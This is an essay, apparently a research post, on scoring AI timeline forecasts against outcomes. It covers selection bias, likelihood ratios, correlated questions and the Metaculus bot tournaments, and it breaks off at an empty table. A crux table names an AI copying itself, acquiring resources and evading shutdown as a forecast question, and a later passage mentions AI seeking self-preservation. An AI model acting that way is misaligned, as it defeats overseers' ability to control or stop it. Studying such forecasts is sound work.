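AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) uses a very different set of questions. The site logs what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI and grades them against dated evidence. By September 4, 2026, it had settled five of its 11 forecasts, and only the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses were Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Amodei's about code, Musk's about AI smarter than any human, and OpenAI head Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

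Someone who read only the ledger would think that people expect far too much of AI, but Todd found that nearly everyone had expected too little over the previous 18 months. Both can be right, because Todd mostly looked at numerical forecasts of benchmarks and revenue, many of them from panels, while the ledger consists of striking claims by famous people.

Widely repeated forecasts would tend to fail even if forecasters as a whole had no bias, because people rarely repeat modest ones, such as a forecast that AI will be somewhat better next year. Suppose a hundred well-informed people guess when AI will reach some milestone, and their guesses scatter evenly around the true date. If journalists quote the five earliest guesses, all five will be too early.

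A collector could also produce the opposite result by choosing confident dismissals, such as Marcus's reply to Schmidt about mathematics. Forecasts that attract little attention can underestimate progress too. jessicata's list, *2025 in AI predictions*, includes her 2023 guess that AI would probably still fail in 2025 at some word puzzle that people find easy. She graded it false and wrote that she had underestimated progress, but few people would have repeated a forecast like that.

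Prominent predictions also tend to be remembered without their probabilities. Yudkowsky gets credit in the ledger for the Olympiad success, though he gave it a probability of at least 16%, so he may have thought it unlikely. Hinton said that AI would do better than radiologists, but his grade in the ledger depended on whether the number of radiologists fell. Grading him on how well AI reads scans would at least have been harder.

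### Why short forecasts fail first

All five of the ledger's settled forecasts had deadlines in 2025 or earlier. Its open ones include the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away. This pattern is expected, because forecasts with earlier deadlines tend to be settled sooner. For example, one person might say that AGI will arrive by the end of 2027, and another that it won't arrive before 2060.

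| AGI arrives in | "By the end of 2027" | "Not before 2060" |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Right, clear in 2027 | Wrong, clear in 2027 |
| 2040 | Wrong, clear in January 2028 | Wrong, clear in 2040 |
| 2065 | Wrong, clear in January 2028 | Right, clear in 2060 |

If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, a 2027 forecast will have failed, but a 2060 forecast cannot have failed yet. Suppose AGI then arrives in 2040. The person who said 2027 was off by 13 years and the person who said 2060 by at least 20, yet for 12 years only the closer forecast counted as a failure. Other people with short timelines will have named 2029 or 2032 and failed as well. Failures accumulate only among the short timelines until AGI arrives, when every open forecast that it would not come until some later date fails at once. The failed AGI dates of the 1960s fit this pattern, and no AGI date from that period could yet have failed by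 being too late.

A year without AGI is still evidence against short timelines, but a likelihood ratio gives a better idea of how much than a tally of failed dates does. Suppose a short-timeline forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in any year, if it hasn't already, and a long-timeline forecaster gives it 2%. Their medians are about 3 and 34 years away. Each year without AGI favors the long-timeline forecaster by 98 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1, and the year it arrives favors the short-timeline forecaster by 10 to 1. After eleven years without AGI, the combined ratio would be about 9 to 1 in favor of the long-timeline forecaster, so if AGI arrived in the twelfth year, the two would be nearly level. A tally of failed dates would have shown only short-timeline failures over those eleven years.

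Questions about *when* something will happen have the opposite problem, because they resolve early only if the event happens early. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the XPT's superforecasters expected AI to win its first Olympiad gold medal in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. AI won one in 2025, so the question has resolved against both groups. If the superforecasters had been right, the question would still be open and could not yet count in their favor.

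An interim review can favor either camp, depending on whether most of its questions ask if something will happen by a deadline or when it will happen. The remedy for both biases is to choose one cutoff date and score every question as of that date, treating "not yet" as an outcome to which each forecaster gave some probability.

### Questions on which the camps disagree

If both camps gave an event a 70% chance, the likelihood ratio is 1 whether or not it happens, so the result doesn't favor either camp. A long record of such questions could show that both camps forecast well or badly, but it would give no reason to trust one more than the other.

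Rosenberg and colleagues reported on the XPT's follow-up, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents worked together to find tests both sides accepted. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were skeptical looked for "cruxes", the questions whose answers would change their minds the most. Most of these questions would resolve by 2030.

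Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. They disagreed mainly about what would happen to people, so they weren't the two timeline camps. The results don't carry over to the dispute about AGI dates, but the method could.

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The staff turned 33 of them into questions that took about ten minutes each to forecast, and four into questions that participants spent about an hour on. Participants gave the probability of each event and then their probability of catastrophe if it happened. The table gives the median forecasts for four events, with likelihood ratios calculated as if each median were one person's forecast.

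| Event by 2030 | Worried group | Skeptics | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches a milestone in coding | 65% | 70% | 1.1 to 1 for skeptics | 1.2 to 1 for worried |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 2 to 1 for skeptics | 1.1 to 1 for worried |
| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 8 to 1 for worried | 4.5 to 1 for skeptics |
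| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25 to 1 for worried | 1.3 to 1 for skeptics |

The coding question barely separates the groups. The mathematics question does, and perhaps surprisingly, the skeptics gave it the higher probability. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems, so the skeptics will score better on this question unless its wording was very demanding. A scorer who assumed that people worried about AI always expect faster progress would have credited the wrong side, so it is better to collect both camps' forecasts on each question than to infer them from their general outlook.

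People can disagree about an event without it being a crux. The groups disagreed a lot about mandatory testing, but the median member of each said the answer wouldn't change their probability of catastrophe at all. The side that turns out to be right will have shown that it understands American regulation better, which neither side thinks has much to do with the main dispute.

Rosenberg and colleagues measured a question's "value of information" to a person, which is how much that person expects their log score on the main question to improve once they learn the answer. In their example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance and gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she'll raise her probability of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she'll lower it to about 16%. Learning the answer is worth about 2% as much to her as learning whether the catastrophe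 will happen. Questions with about this value ranked near the top for the worried group.

They also measured how much the gap between two people would be expected to shrink when a question resolved. The question about METR did best, and would be expected to narrow the gap for the median pair, with one person from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that narrowing would come if METR found nothing, because the worried group would then become slightly less worried.

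The Forecasting Research Institute suggested in its summary that when people disagree this much, probably no single question can bring them much closer, because if one could, they would already disagree less. A comparison of the timeline camps will therefore probably need many questions, each of which matters a little.

Popular questions are probably not the best source of informative ones. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to generate 75 questions whose answers would change participants' minds about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute compared some of these with the AI questions that had drawn the most activity on two forecasting platforms. The average interview question resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative about whether AI would cause human extinction. That multiple is uncertain because only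 eight superforecasters supplied the probabilities, but choosing questions by popularity seems to be a milder form of the mistake of choosing predictions by how much attention they get.

### A procedure for building the list

Someone who wants to compare the two camps could do it like this:

1. Write down the questions, how they will resolve and who will judge them before anyone knows the outcomes. For past forecasts, take every question that a tournament asked instead of picking among them.
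2. Let both camps nominate questions, and get a probability from each camp on all of them. Questions on which they agree do no harm to a likelihood ratio, but they pad a count of successes.
3. Sort the questions into categories, such as benchmarks, revenue, adoption, jobs and computing power, and fix the weight of each category in advance.
4. Add two simple rules as extra forecasters. One predicts no change, and the other extends the recent trend.
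5. Set a cutoff date, score everything as of that date, and publish the open questions next to the resolved ones.

Weighting the questions is the hardest part, because the camps disagree about how much benchmarks matter compared with real-world use. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, averaging by category made progress look slower than counting every prediction equally did. No set of weights is neutral, so it may be best for each camp to state its own in advance and for the scorer to publish both results, since a lead that holds under the other camp's weights is much more convincing.

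Comparing forecasters with the no-change rule shows how much they added to what anyone could have looked up. In the AI Digest survey that Epoch AI analyzed, the rule would have done far worse than the median respondent on all five benchmarks. But it would have beaten respondents on public opinion, because the share of Americans naming technology as the country's top problem had been about 0.45% for most of 2024 and rose only slightly. Individual XPT participants couldn't beat either simple rule overall. Prieto used an easier comparison, a forecast spread evenly over the range of possible answers, which ignores even the current value, and about 70% of the crowd's forecasts beat it.

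For the trend rule, the scorer also has to choose whether the trend adds points or multiplies the score, which Todd found easy to get wrong, and whether it starts before or after progress sped up in 2024. Someone who picks the trend after seeing the results will be tempted to pick the one that fits them, so it's better to include several from the beginning.

The choice of judges matters too. The worried group found it especially informative to ask whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question said the result wouldn't affect them, mostly because they didn't share those researchers' way of thinking. Scoring the timeline camps on whether Erdil or Kokotajlo changes his mind would have the same problem.

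Vague wording can spoil a question that both sides care about. One participant said his answer to a question about whether AI systems seek resources and self-preservation depended so much on who was judging that "this forecast is essentially meaningless".

The available answers should also cover what both camps expect. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether slow, moderate or rapid progress would best match reality by 2030, but reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. It agreed to correct this after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, pointed out the difference. The distinction matters most for people who expect less progress than even the slow scenario describes, because "slow" is the closest answer they can give.

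### How a biased list shows itself

The simplest check is to show someone who knows both camps the questions, without the outcomes or forecasts, and ask which camp will come out ahead. If that person can tell, the choice of questions has probably decided the answer in advance. This is easy to tell for the ledger, because its settled forecasts are mostly dramatic claims with close deadlines.

Another check is to remove one category at a time and see whether the verdict changes. The 69 Metaculus questions would fail this check, because the crowd looks too optimistic without the benchmark questions and too pessimistic without the computing and publication questions. An overall finding of no bias can therefore hide opposite biases in different categories. Prieto also found no bias in an earlier Metaculus series, but its 34 resolved questions were too few to break down by category.

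The simple rules can also expose a lopsided list of questions. If the no-change rule scores near the top, the list probably consists mostly of things that rarely move, which favors cautious forecasters. If it comes last on every question, the scorer probably chose only things that were rising fast.

In June 2023, 42 of the tournament's questions were still open or had no clear answer, and many of the open ones would resolve in the period when AI progress sped up. If most of the open forecasts belong to one camp, as the long-dated ones in the ledger do, it's too early to compare the camps by counting failures.

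Todd's review is skewed in the opposite direction from the ledger. The five formal forecasts he checked were all about quantities that had been rising. Adding the questions on economic output and employment, which most forecasters got right, would have made the forecasters look better. But it would have done little to show which of them to trust, because most gave the same answer.

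## Scoring the difference and testing it against luck

Once both camps have forecast the same questions, it is easy to see which scored better. It is harder to tell whether the gap came from better judgment or luck, because that depends on how many separate tests the questions amount to. The four resolved XPT questions about AI show the problem. They compare experts with superforecasters, not the two timeline camps, but the arithmetic would be the same.

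### Four questions about one surprise

The table shows likelihood ratios in the experts' favor, calculated from the two groups' probabilities. The last column gives the running product of the ratios.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 | 8 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 | 17 |
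| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 | 65 |

If the questions were independent, the evidence would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. Someone who started out undecided between the two groups should then be about 98% sure that the experts' probabilities were the better guide.

But multiplying the ratios treats the four outcomes as independent, as if the superforecasters had given all four together a chance of 1 in 32,000 and the experts 1 in 500. Few of them would have meant that. A superforecaster who learned that AI had done surprisingly well on MATH would surely have raised her forecast for the Olympiad too.

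At the other extreme, suppose everyone had been certain that if AI won Olympiad gold by July 2025, it would also reach the other three scores. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the gold medal alone, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The experts' lead would shrink to 3.7 to 1.

The truth is probably much closer to this extreme. Language models set the records on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The Olympiad could have been a more separate test if a program built only to search for formal proofs had won it. But Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as writing that his team used a general reasoning model and not a "narrow, task-specific methodology". The same unexpected progress in language models therefore led to all four outcomes, so anyone who underestimated it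 on one question was likely to underestimate it on the others.

### The effective number of questions

Statisticians have a simple way to adjust for this. Suppose there are n questions, and the gap between the two sides' scores varies by the same amount on each. If the questions are independent, the variance of the average gap is the variance of a single gap divided by n. If any two gaps have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The n related questions are then worth as much as this many independent ones:

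effective number of questions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Four questions count as four when r = 0 and as one when r = 1. When r = 0.8, they count as 4/3.4, or about 1.2.

For the XPT, the geometric mean of the four likelihood ratios is about 2.8. This is the typical evidence from one question, and raising it to the power of the effective number gives a combined ratio. The formula is exact for averages and only a rule of thumb for likelihood ratios, but it shows how much the correlation matters.

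| Correlation between questions | Effective number | Experts' lead | Confidence in the experts, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 65 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 14 to 1 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5.3 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 74% |

Four questions are too few to measure r, so 0.8 is a judgment. Someone who thinks the Olympiad was a partly separate test might prefer 0.5. Any value from 0.5 upward gives a lead between 2.8 and 5.3 to 1, so the exact choice matters much less than whether to treat the questions as independent.

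Forecasting tournaments have the same problem. In late 2024, Metaculus ran one with several hundred questions and gave groups of related questions less weight so that a single event couldn't decide the ranking.

Different records can also share questions, which matters when combining them. The MATH benchmark appeared in both Steinhardt's contest and the XPT, and Yudkowsky, Christiano and the XPT's participants all forecast the Olympiad gold medal. If the short-timeline view does well in each of these records, it may seem to have passed several separate tests, but much of the evidence comes from the same few events.

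### What the probabilities refer to

The experts' lead also depends on what the percentages mean. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't explain in its summary how it calculated them. The experts can't have given a 43.5% chance to one exact QuALITY score, so the benchmark figures are probably tail probabilities, meaning the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one.

This makes no difference for the Olympiad. Participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold, and we can turn that into a yes-or-no question about whether AI would win by July 2025. The ratio of 3.7 is then exact.

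For a benchmark score, the likelihood ratio should compare the probability each group put near the actual score, not the probability it put on that score or higher. Suppose both groups' MATH forecasts followed bell curves of equal width. The superforecasters' 9.3% would mean the result was 1.32 standard deviations above their median, and the experts' 21.4% would mean it was 0.79 above theirs. At those points, the experts' curve is 1.75 times as high as the superforecasters', so the ratio falls from 2.3 to 1.75.

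The same correction lowers the MMLU ratio from 3.5 to 2.3 and the QuALITY ratio from 2.2 to 1.4. The product of all four ratios falls from 65 to about 21. With a correlation of 0.8, the lead falls from 3.4:1 to about 2.5:1. If the experts' curves were wider than the superforecasters', the lead would fall further.

Real forecasts don't follow bell curves exactly, so these figures are only approximate. The evidence probably favors the experts by about 2 or 3 to 1, which is a reason to trust them somewhat more on AI but a weak reason to ignore the superforecasters.

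### How many questions it takes

Suppose one camp really is slightly better at forecasting, and its average lead per question is 0.2 times the standard deviation of the gap between the camps' scores across questions. A scorer wants to know how many questions it would take to detect that lead.

The usual test treats a lead as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, where the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions. Luck will sometimes push a real lead below that threshold. A true lead must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 plus 0.84) to have an 80% chance of passing the test, known as 80% power. Reaching that power with a true lead of 0.2 standard deviations therefore takes about (2.8/0.2)², or 196, questions.

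Detecting a lead of 0.5 standard deviations would take about 32 questions, while a lead of 0.1 would take 784, because halving the lead quadruples the number of questions needed.

The XPT has 38 resolved questions. Even if they were all independent, a lead of 0.2 standard deviations per question would have reached significance only about 23% of the time. So the Forecasting Research Institute's failure to find a significant difference between the groups isn't surprising, and it doesn't show that they were equally good. The institute reported a gap of 0.18 standard deviations, but that figure can't go into this formula because the institute measured it against the differences between participants, not between questions.

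Correlation between questions makes the problem worse. If the questions came in groups of four, like the XPT's AI questions, with a correlation of 0.8 inside each group, a scorer would need about 670 questions to get as much information as 196 independent ones would give. If every pair of questions on a list had a correlation of just 0.1, the list could never give more information than ten independent questions, however long it was. Hundreds of AI benchmarks that all depend on the progress of the same few models would therefore not be enough. The scorer would need questions about different subjects and years.

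Adding forecasters doesn't make up for a shortage of questions. Averaging 80 people's forecasts removes much of the luck in each person's guesses, but all 80 were scored on the same outcomes. If progress in language models had stalled in 2023, the superforecasters would have looked accurate as a group. The AI Digest comparison has the same limitation, since it used only five benchmarks.

### A contest without a winner

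Metaculus has run several tournaments in which ten of its professional forecasters compete against the ten best AI forecasting bots. Because they were all run in much the same way, they are useful examples of what decided and undecided contests look like.

Metaculus averages each team's forecasts and compares them using a score based on the log score. On a yes-or-no question, a one-point lead means a team gave about 1% more probability to what happened, such as 50.5% instead of 50%. A negative score means the bots did worse. The first five intervals below come from Metaculus. The last is a rough calculation from the p-value in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

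| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6 |

In summer 2026, the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935). The change since the spring could also easily be due to luck (p = 0.784).

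By contrast, when the professionals won a year earlier, Metaculus calculated that they would have done that well only once in 100,000 tries if the bots had been equally good.

The sample-size formula explains the contrast. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points and varied by about 42 points from question to question. Detecting it would have taken about 35 questions, and the teams shared 93. In spring 2026, the gap varied by about 18 points, and the teams shared 99 questions. With that much variation, it would take about 1,650 questions to detect a true lead of 1.25 points and about 38,000 to detect a lead of 0.26.

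The summer null result is still informative, as the AI Digest's was, because its interval excludes the 20-point lead that the professionals had in 2025. This is a good reason to weight the two teams about equally.

The professionals clearly won the seasons before and after late 2024, but that season's interval just included zero, so someone who looked only at it could have been misled into calling the teams equal. Metaculus later noted that the bots' true score might have been around −15 in all four early tournaments.

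The scoring method can also change who wins. In spring 2026, the professionals beat the bots on 64% of the 99 questions. If each question had been a fair coin toss, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so counting wins would have given the professionals a clear victory. But many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, and the average scores were nearly level.

Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* recommends committing to a scoring method before collecting data, because people who know the results can usually find a method that favors the side they prefer.

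Ranking many individuals adds another kind of luck. If a hundred equally skilled forecasters took the same test, about five would differ significantly from the average by chance, and one or two of them might gain a reputation for skill as a result. Metaculus considers its ranking of individual professionals and bots less rigorous than its comparison of teams, because comparing more participants makes it likelier that luck will put one in the wrong place.

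### Forecasts of rare events

Luck works differently on events that both sides consider unlikely. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 2% chance of happening each year, and another gives it 0.1%. Each quiet year favors the second forecaster only slightly, by 99.9 to 98. After 20 quiet years, the second is ahead by about 1.5 to 1. If the catastrophe happens the next year, that year favors the first forecaster by 20 to 1, leaving the first ahead overall by almost 14 to 1.

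Even if an estimate of 2% a year is right, there is a two-in-three chance that nothing will happen for 20 years, so someone with a lower, less accurate estimate will probably have the better record for decades. Sempere made the same point about a pandemic with a 2% annual chance, which takes 50 years to arrive on average. Until it does, the people who predicted almost no chance will look better than the people who got it right.

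The skeptics still deserve some credit for the quiet years, since otherwise someone could predict disaster every year without being penalized. The log score gives them that credit at the right rate, with about 156 quiet years needed to make up for their 20-to-1 loss from one event.

The Brier score, which only mildly penalizes missed long shots, would barely separate the two. Over all 21 years, including the catastrophe, the worried forecaster would average about 0.046 and the relaxed one about 0.048.

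The XPT's questions about rare events that didn't happen are of this kind, so they can do little to distinguish a forecaster who understood the risks from one who always expects things to stay the same.

The timeline dispute involves similar forecasts, such as the 10% chance Erdil gave in 2025 to a tenfold acceleration within a decade. Suppose someone in the short-timeline camp gave it 50%. The result will favor Erdil's forecast by 1.8 to 1 if the acceleration doesn't happen by 2035, and the other forecast by 5 to 1 if it does. Until then, each year without the acceleration will slightly improve Erdil's record, even if 50% was the better forecast in 2025.

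### Christiano, Yudkowsky and one gold medal

Public, numerical disagreements between people in different camps are rare. The best-known example is the one between Christiano and Yudkowsky about Olympiad gold.

Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a few months after he had given a forecast of 8% and Yudkowsky one of at least 16%. The AI had to win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 and be built before that Olympiad. Christiano also gave AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem on the exam. At the time, he gave transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040, so his median was at least 18 years away.

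Christiano worked out in advance how much credit each of them would deserve. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain "1 bit", meaning the odds in his favor would double, because he had given it a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%. If it didn't, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%, a ratio of about 1.1. Christiano could gain very little by being right because both men thought gold was unlikely.

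Christiano also wrote that Yudkowsky should state a higher probability beforehand if he wanted more credit for a win. Yudkowsky didn't, so Christiano treated his forecast as exactly 16%.

In July 2025, AI reached the gold-medal standard. Yudkowsky and Christiano's terms had been somewhat loose. Yudkowsky had talked about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had meant an AI built before the contest, as he explained in comments on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Commenters argued about whether the result counted, but the market resolved to yes with Christiano's agreement.

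Yudkowsky won by 2 to 1. But a commenter had objected at the start that nobody should double their trust in Yudkowsky over one question that neither man had spent much time on. The commenter would have raised Yudkowsky's weight by about 5% if he won. Christiano largely agreed, moved the calculation to a footnote, and added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

He had two good reasons. People already had other evidence about both men, and this result wasn't independent of it. The bet also compared a few hours of each man's thinking, whereas people want to know whose general picture of AI is right. Christiano thought the Olympiad tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in and had little bearing on extrapolating trends, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

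Another commenter put the chance at 30%, nearly twice Yudkowsky's figure and almost four times Christiano's. When asked why, the commenter cited only an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought. That guess beat both experts' forecasts, which is a good reason not to read too much into one question.

The score also depends on whom Yudkowsky is compared with. On a similar question in the 2022 XPT, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold by July 2025, so Yudkowsky's 16% beats theirs by about 7 to 1. The XPT's experts gave 8.6% and did about as well as Christiano.

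Christiano also said he expected a gold medal for AI to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. He would make that change because the medal is direct evidence about AI. Separately, the medal shifts weight from Christiano to Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky had thought it more likely. An onlooker who averages their revised forecasts using the new weights has fully accounted for the medal and shouldn't shift the average again because of it.

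The disagreement was also hard to turn into forecasting questions. Christiano wanted questions on which Yudkowsky would make the surprising prediction, but the two couldn't find any that would resolve in time. Yudkowsky had offered events that he thought were likelier on Christiano's view, such as the world economy doubling within four years before AI ends the world. Christiano was willing to bet on that, but couldn't find terms that would let Yudkowsky collect his winnings any earlier than just before the end.

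### Whether forecasting skill lasts

Past scores are useful only if people who did well keep doing well. If the differences between forecasters were all luck, last year's winners would be average this year.

Psychologists have tested this with forecasting tournaments on world politics and found that differences in accuracy are not all luck. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied two seasons of one such tournament and described forecasting skill as a stable trait. People with very accurate records tended to keep them. Intelligence, measured before the forecasting began, also consistently predicted accuracy.

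The organizers of a similar tournament picked the original superforecasters solely by their rank at the end of a season, which usually lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). By the formula above, 100 independent questions give an 80% chance of detecting a lead of about 0.28 standard deviations per question. A season was therefore long enough to find people who were much better than average, but not to separate people of nearly equal skill.

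Some of the differences between forecasters were large. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a forecaster who was always 80% confident, and right 80% of the time, would have ranked in the middle of the tournament, while one who was always 93% confident, and right 93% of the time, would have been close to the best superforecasters. On the Brier scale used here, their scores would be roughly 0.16 and 0.07.

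The top scorers in any contest have usually been lucky as well as skilled, so their lead tends to shrink in the next one. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a newsletter article, describes a test that Himmelstein and others at the Forecasting Research Institute developed to find good forecasters without running a long tournament. Scores on the test predict more than 60% of the variation in how well people forecast elsewhere, a correlation of nearly 0.8. We should therefore expect someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the test to be about 0.8 standard deviations above average elsewhere.

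A test like this might help with long-timeline writers who have no record to score, since they could take it without waiting years for questions to resolve. But it would measure general forecasting skill rather than their understanding of AI.

All of this research is about individuals, but a camp can lead for several years without unusual skill if its members share a belief that happens to suit the period. Someone who always expects rapid AI progress will beat more cautious forecasters on benchmark questions for as long as progress is rapid, and will seem to have a lasting talent. The same person would have lost on the Metaculus questions about computing power, where progress was slower than the crowd expected. Beating other forecasters on both kinds of question would be much stronger evidence of skill than winning twice as many benchmark questions.

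## Judging whether past questions resemble the arrival of AGI

A forecaster can be more skilled than others at benchmark questions for years and still be no better at predicting when AGI will arrive, because the date depends partly on something those questions don't cover.

### Pace and distance

An AGI forecast combines an estimate of the pace, which is how fast AI's measured abilities are rising, with an estimate of the distance, which is how much further they have to rise to count as AGI. If progress is steady, the time left is the distance divided by the pace. For example, if AI gains ten points a year on some scale, AGI is six years away at a distance of 60 points and 20 years away at a distance of 200. Questions about benchmarks such as MATH and FrontierMath have tested people's forecasts of the pace, but none of them has tested a forecast of the distance.

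Lifland and Erdil could agree about every benchmark and still differ by more than a decade on when AGI will arrive, because Lifland thinks benchmarks are a much better guide to AGI than Erdil does. Suppose that in 2025 their median forecasts are 2031 and 2045, or six and 20 years away. If they agreed about the pace of progress, Erdil would have to think that more than three times as much progress remained before AGI as Lifland does. If new results then convinced both that AI was moving twice as fast as they had thought, Lifland's six years would become three and Erdil's 20 would become ten. Both would have made the same mistake about the pace, so the results would give no new reason to prefer either's estimate of how much progress remained.

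Their actual disagreement is more complicated, since they also differ about the future pace. Lifland expects AI to speed up AI research a great deal, and Erdil doubts it. METR's estimate that AI has already sped up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold is evidence for Lifland's view, though it is far short of the tenfold acceleration that Erdil thought unlikely.

Erdil argues that no benchmark captures the ability to automate remote work. People who extrapolate to AGI are therefore extrapolating a general impression of how intelligent AI seems, and nobody knows how impressive a system must be before it can do most remote jobs. He also cites Moravec's paradox, that machines often do worst at what people find easiest. By his estimate, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the extended online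 research that AI agents do. If that advantage keeps shrinking as tasks come to resemble ordinary work, the remaining progress to AGI will take longer than scores on short, well-defined problems suggest.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled Kokotajlo's intuition that AI was not far from AGI, from around the time they began writing the scenario in early 2024. AI already seemed very good at things other than long-horizon agency, the ability to keep making progress on tasks with very many steps, so companies mainly had to train that. On this view, METR's time-horizon chart measures most of the remaining distance to AGI. If other abilities are missing too, the chart could keep rising on schedule while AGI stayed far away.

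Kokotajlo and Erdil had already compared dates in *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue with Cotra. Each gave a median for when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo said four years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40, although all three had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. By April 2025, Erdil had halved his figure for a very similar milestone. Anyone who wants to score his view of how far off AGI is has to say whether they mean his 2023 estimate or his 2025 one.

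Lifland has estimated pace and distance separately, by first forecasting when AI will saturate RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research problems, and then identifying the gaps between that and automating a research engineer's job. The AI Digest's respondents forecast the 2025 RE-Bench score almost perfectly, which is a success on the first step. But Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's tasks are clean, give good feedback and rarely run in parallel, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. The AI Digest survey had no question about how long those gaps would take to close.

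The XPT's participants showed how much the choice of finish line matters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them about several milestones during the tournament and in the survey that followed, and Hadshar reports these medians:

| Milestone | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| One AI passes four set tests, including a two-hour conversation with a hostile questioner and an old Atari game | Even odds by 2060 | Even odds by 2046 |
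| Cheap AI can fully replace human labor, or something equally profound happens | 13% by 2070 | 20% by 2070 |
| World output in some year exceeds every earlier year's by more than 15% | 3.8% by 2070 | 15% by 2070 |

Each person presumably had one view of how fast AI was improving, yet the superforecasters' answers ranged from even odds by 2060 to less than 4% by 2070. Many of them evidently thought AI would pass the tests decades before it could replace workers. The larger number of people answering the two later questions doesn't explain the gap, because the superforecasters who took the follow-up survey had also said 2060 in the tournament. Their benchmark misses are a reason to move all three forecasts earlier, but they don't help us decide how far apart the milestones should be.

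### Time span

Most scored AI questions resolved within about three years. The long-timeline camp puts AGI at least 20 years away, so using past records to weight its forecasts assumes that accuracy on short-range questions carries over to much longer-range ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether participants' accuracy in the XPT was related to their beliefs about risks to humanity by 2100. It ranked participants by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions, split them into quarters and compared the quarters' risk estimates. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

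Nobody knows what will happen by 2100, so the institute could compare forecasters' short-run accuracy only with their long-run opinions, not with their long-run accuracy. It found that giving the accurate forecasters more weight would have left the group's view of the risks roughly unchanged. Weighting people by their records can change a combined forecast only when accurate and inaccurate forecasters disagree. If the best and worst forecasters on a panel both predicted AGI in 2050 on average, any weighting of the two groups would also give 2050.

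The ranking also depends on only 38 questions, so luck could easily have hidden a modest true correlation. And the risks were catastrophes, about which the two timeline camps don't necessarily disagree. The institute will be able to check again after 2030, when the next set of questions resolves and it can score people over roughly eight years.

A direct test needs forecasts that are decades old. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments produced the first superforecasters, had some. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Some were about which countries would openly declare themselves nuclear powers. Others, made only in 1997, were about which national borders would change through secession,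 force or negotiation. The researchers picked these subjects because they change slowly, which gave long-range forecasters a fair chance of being right.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Specialists were those whose career or writing had centered on the subject. There were four for nuclear weapons in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and nine for borders. The table gives average Brier scores over all three time spans, and lower scores are better.

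| Subject | Specialists | Others | Share of cases that changed within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
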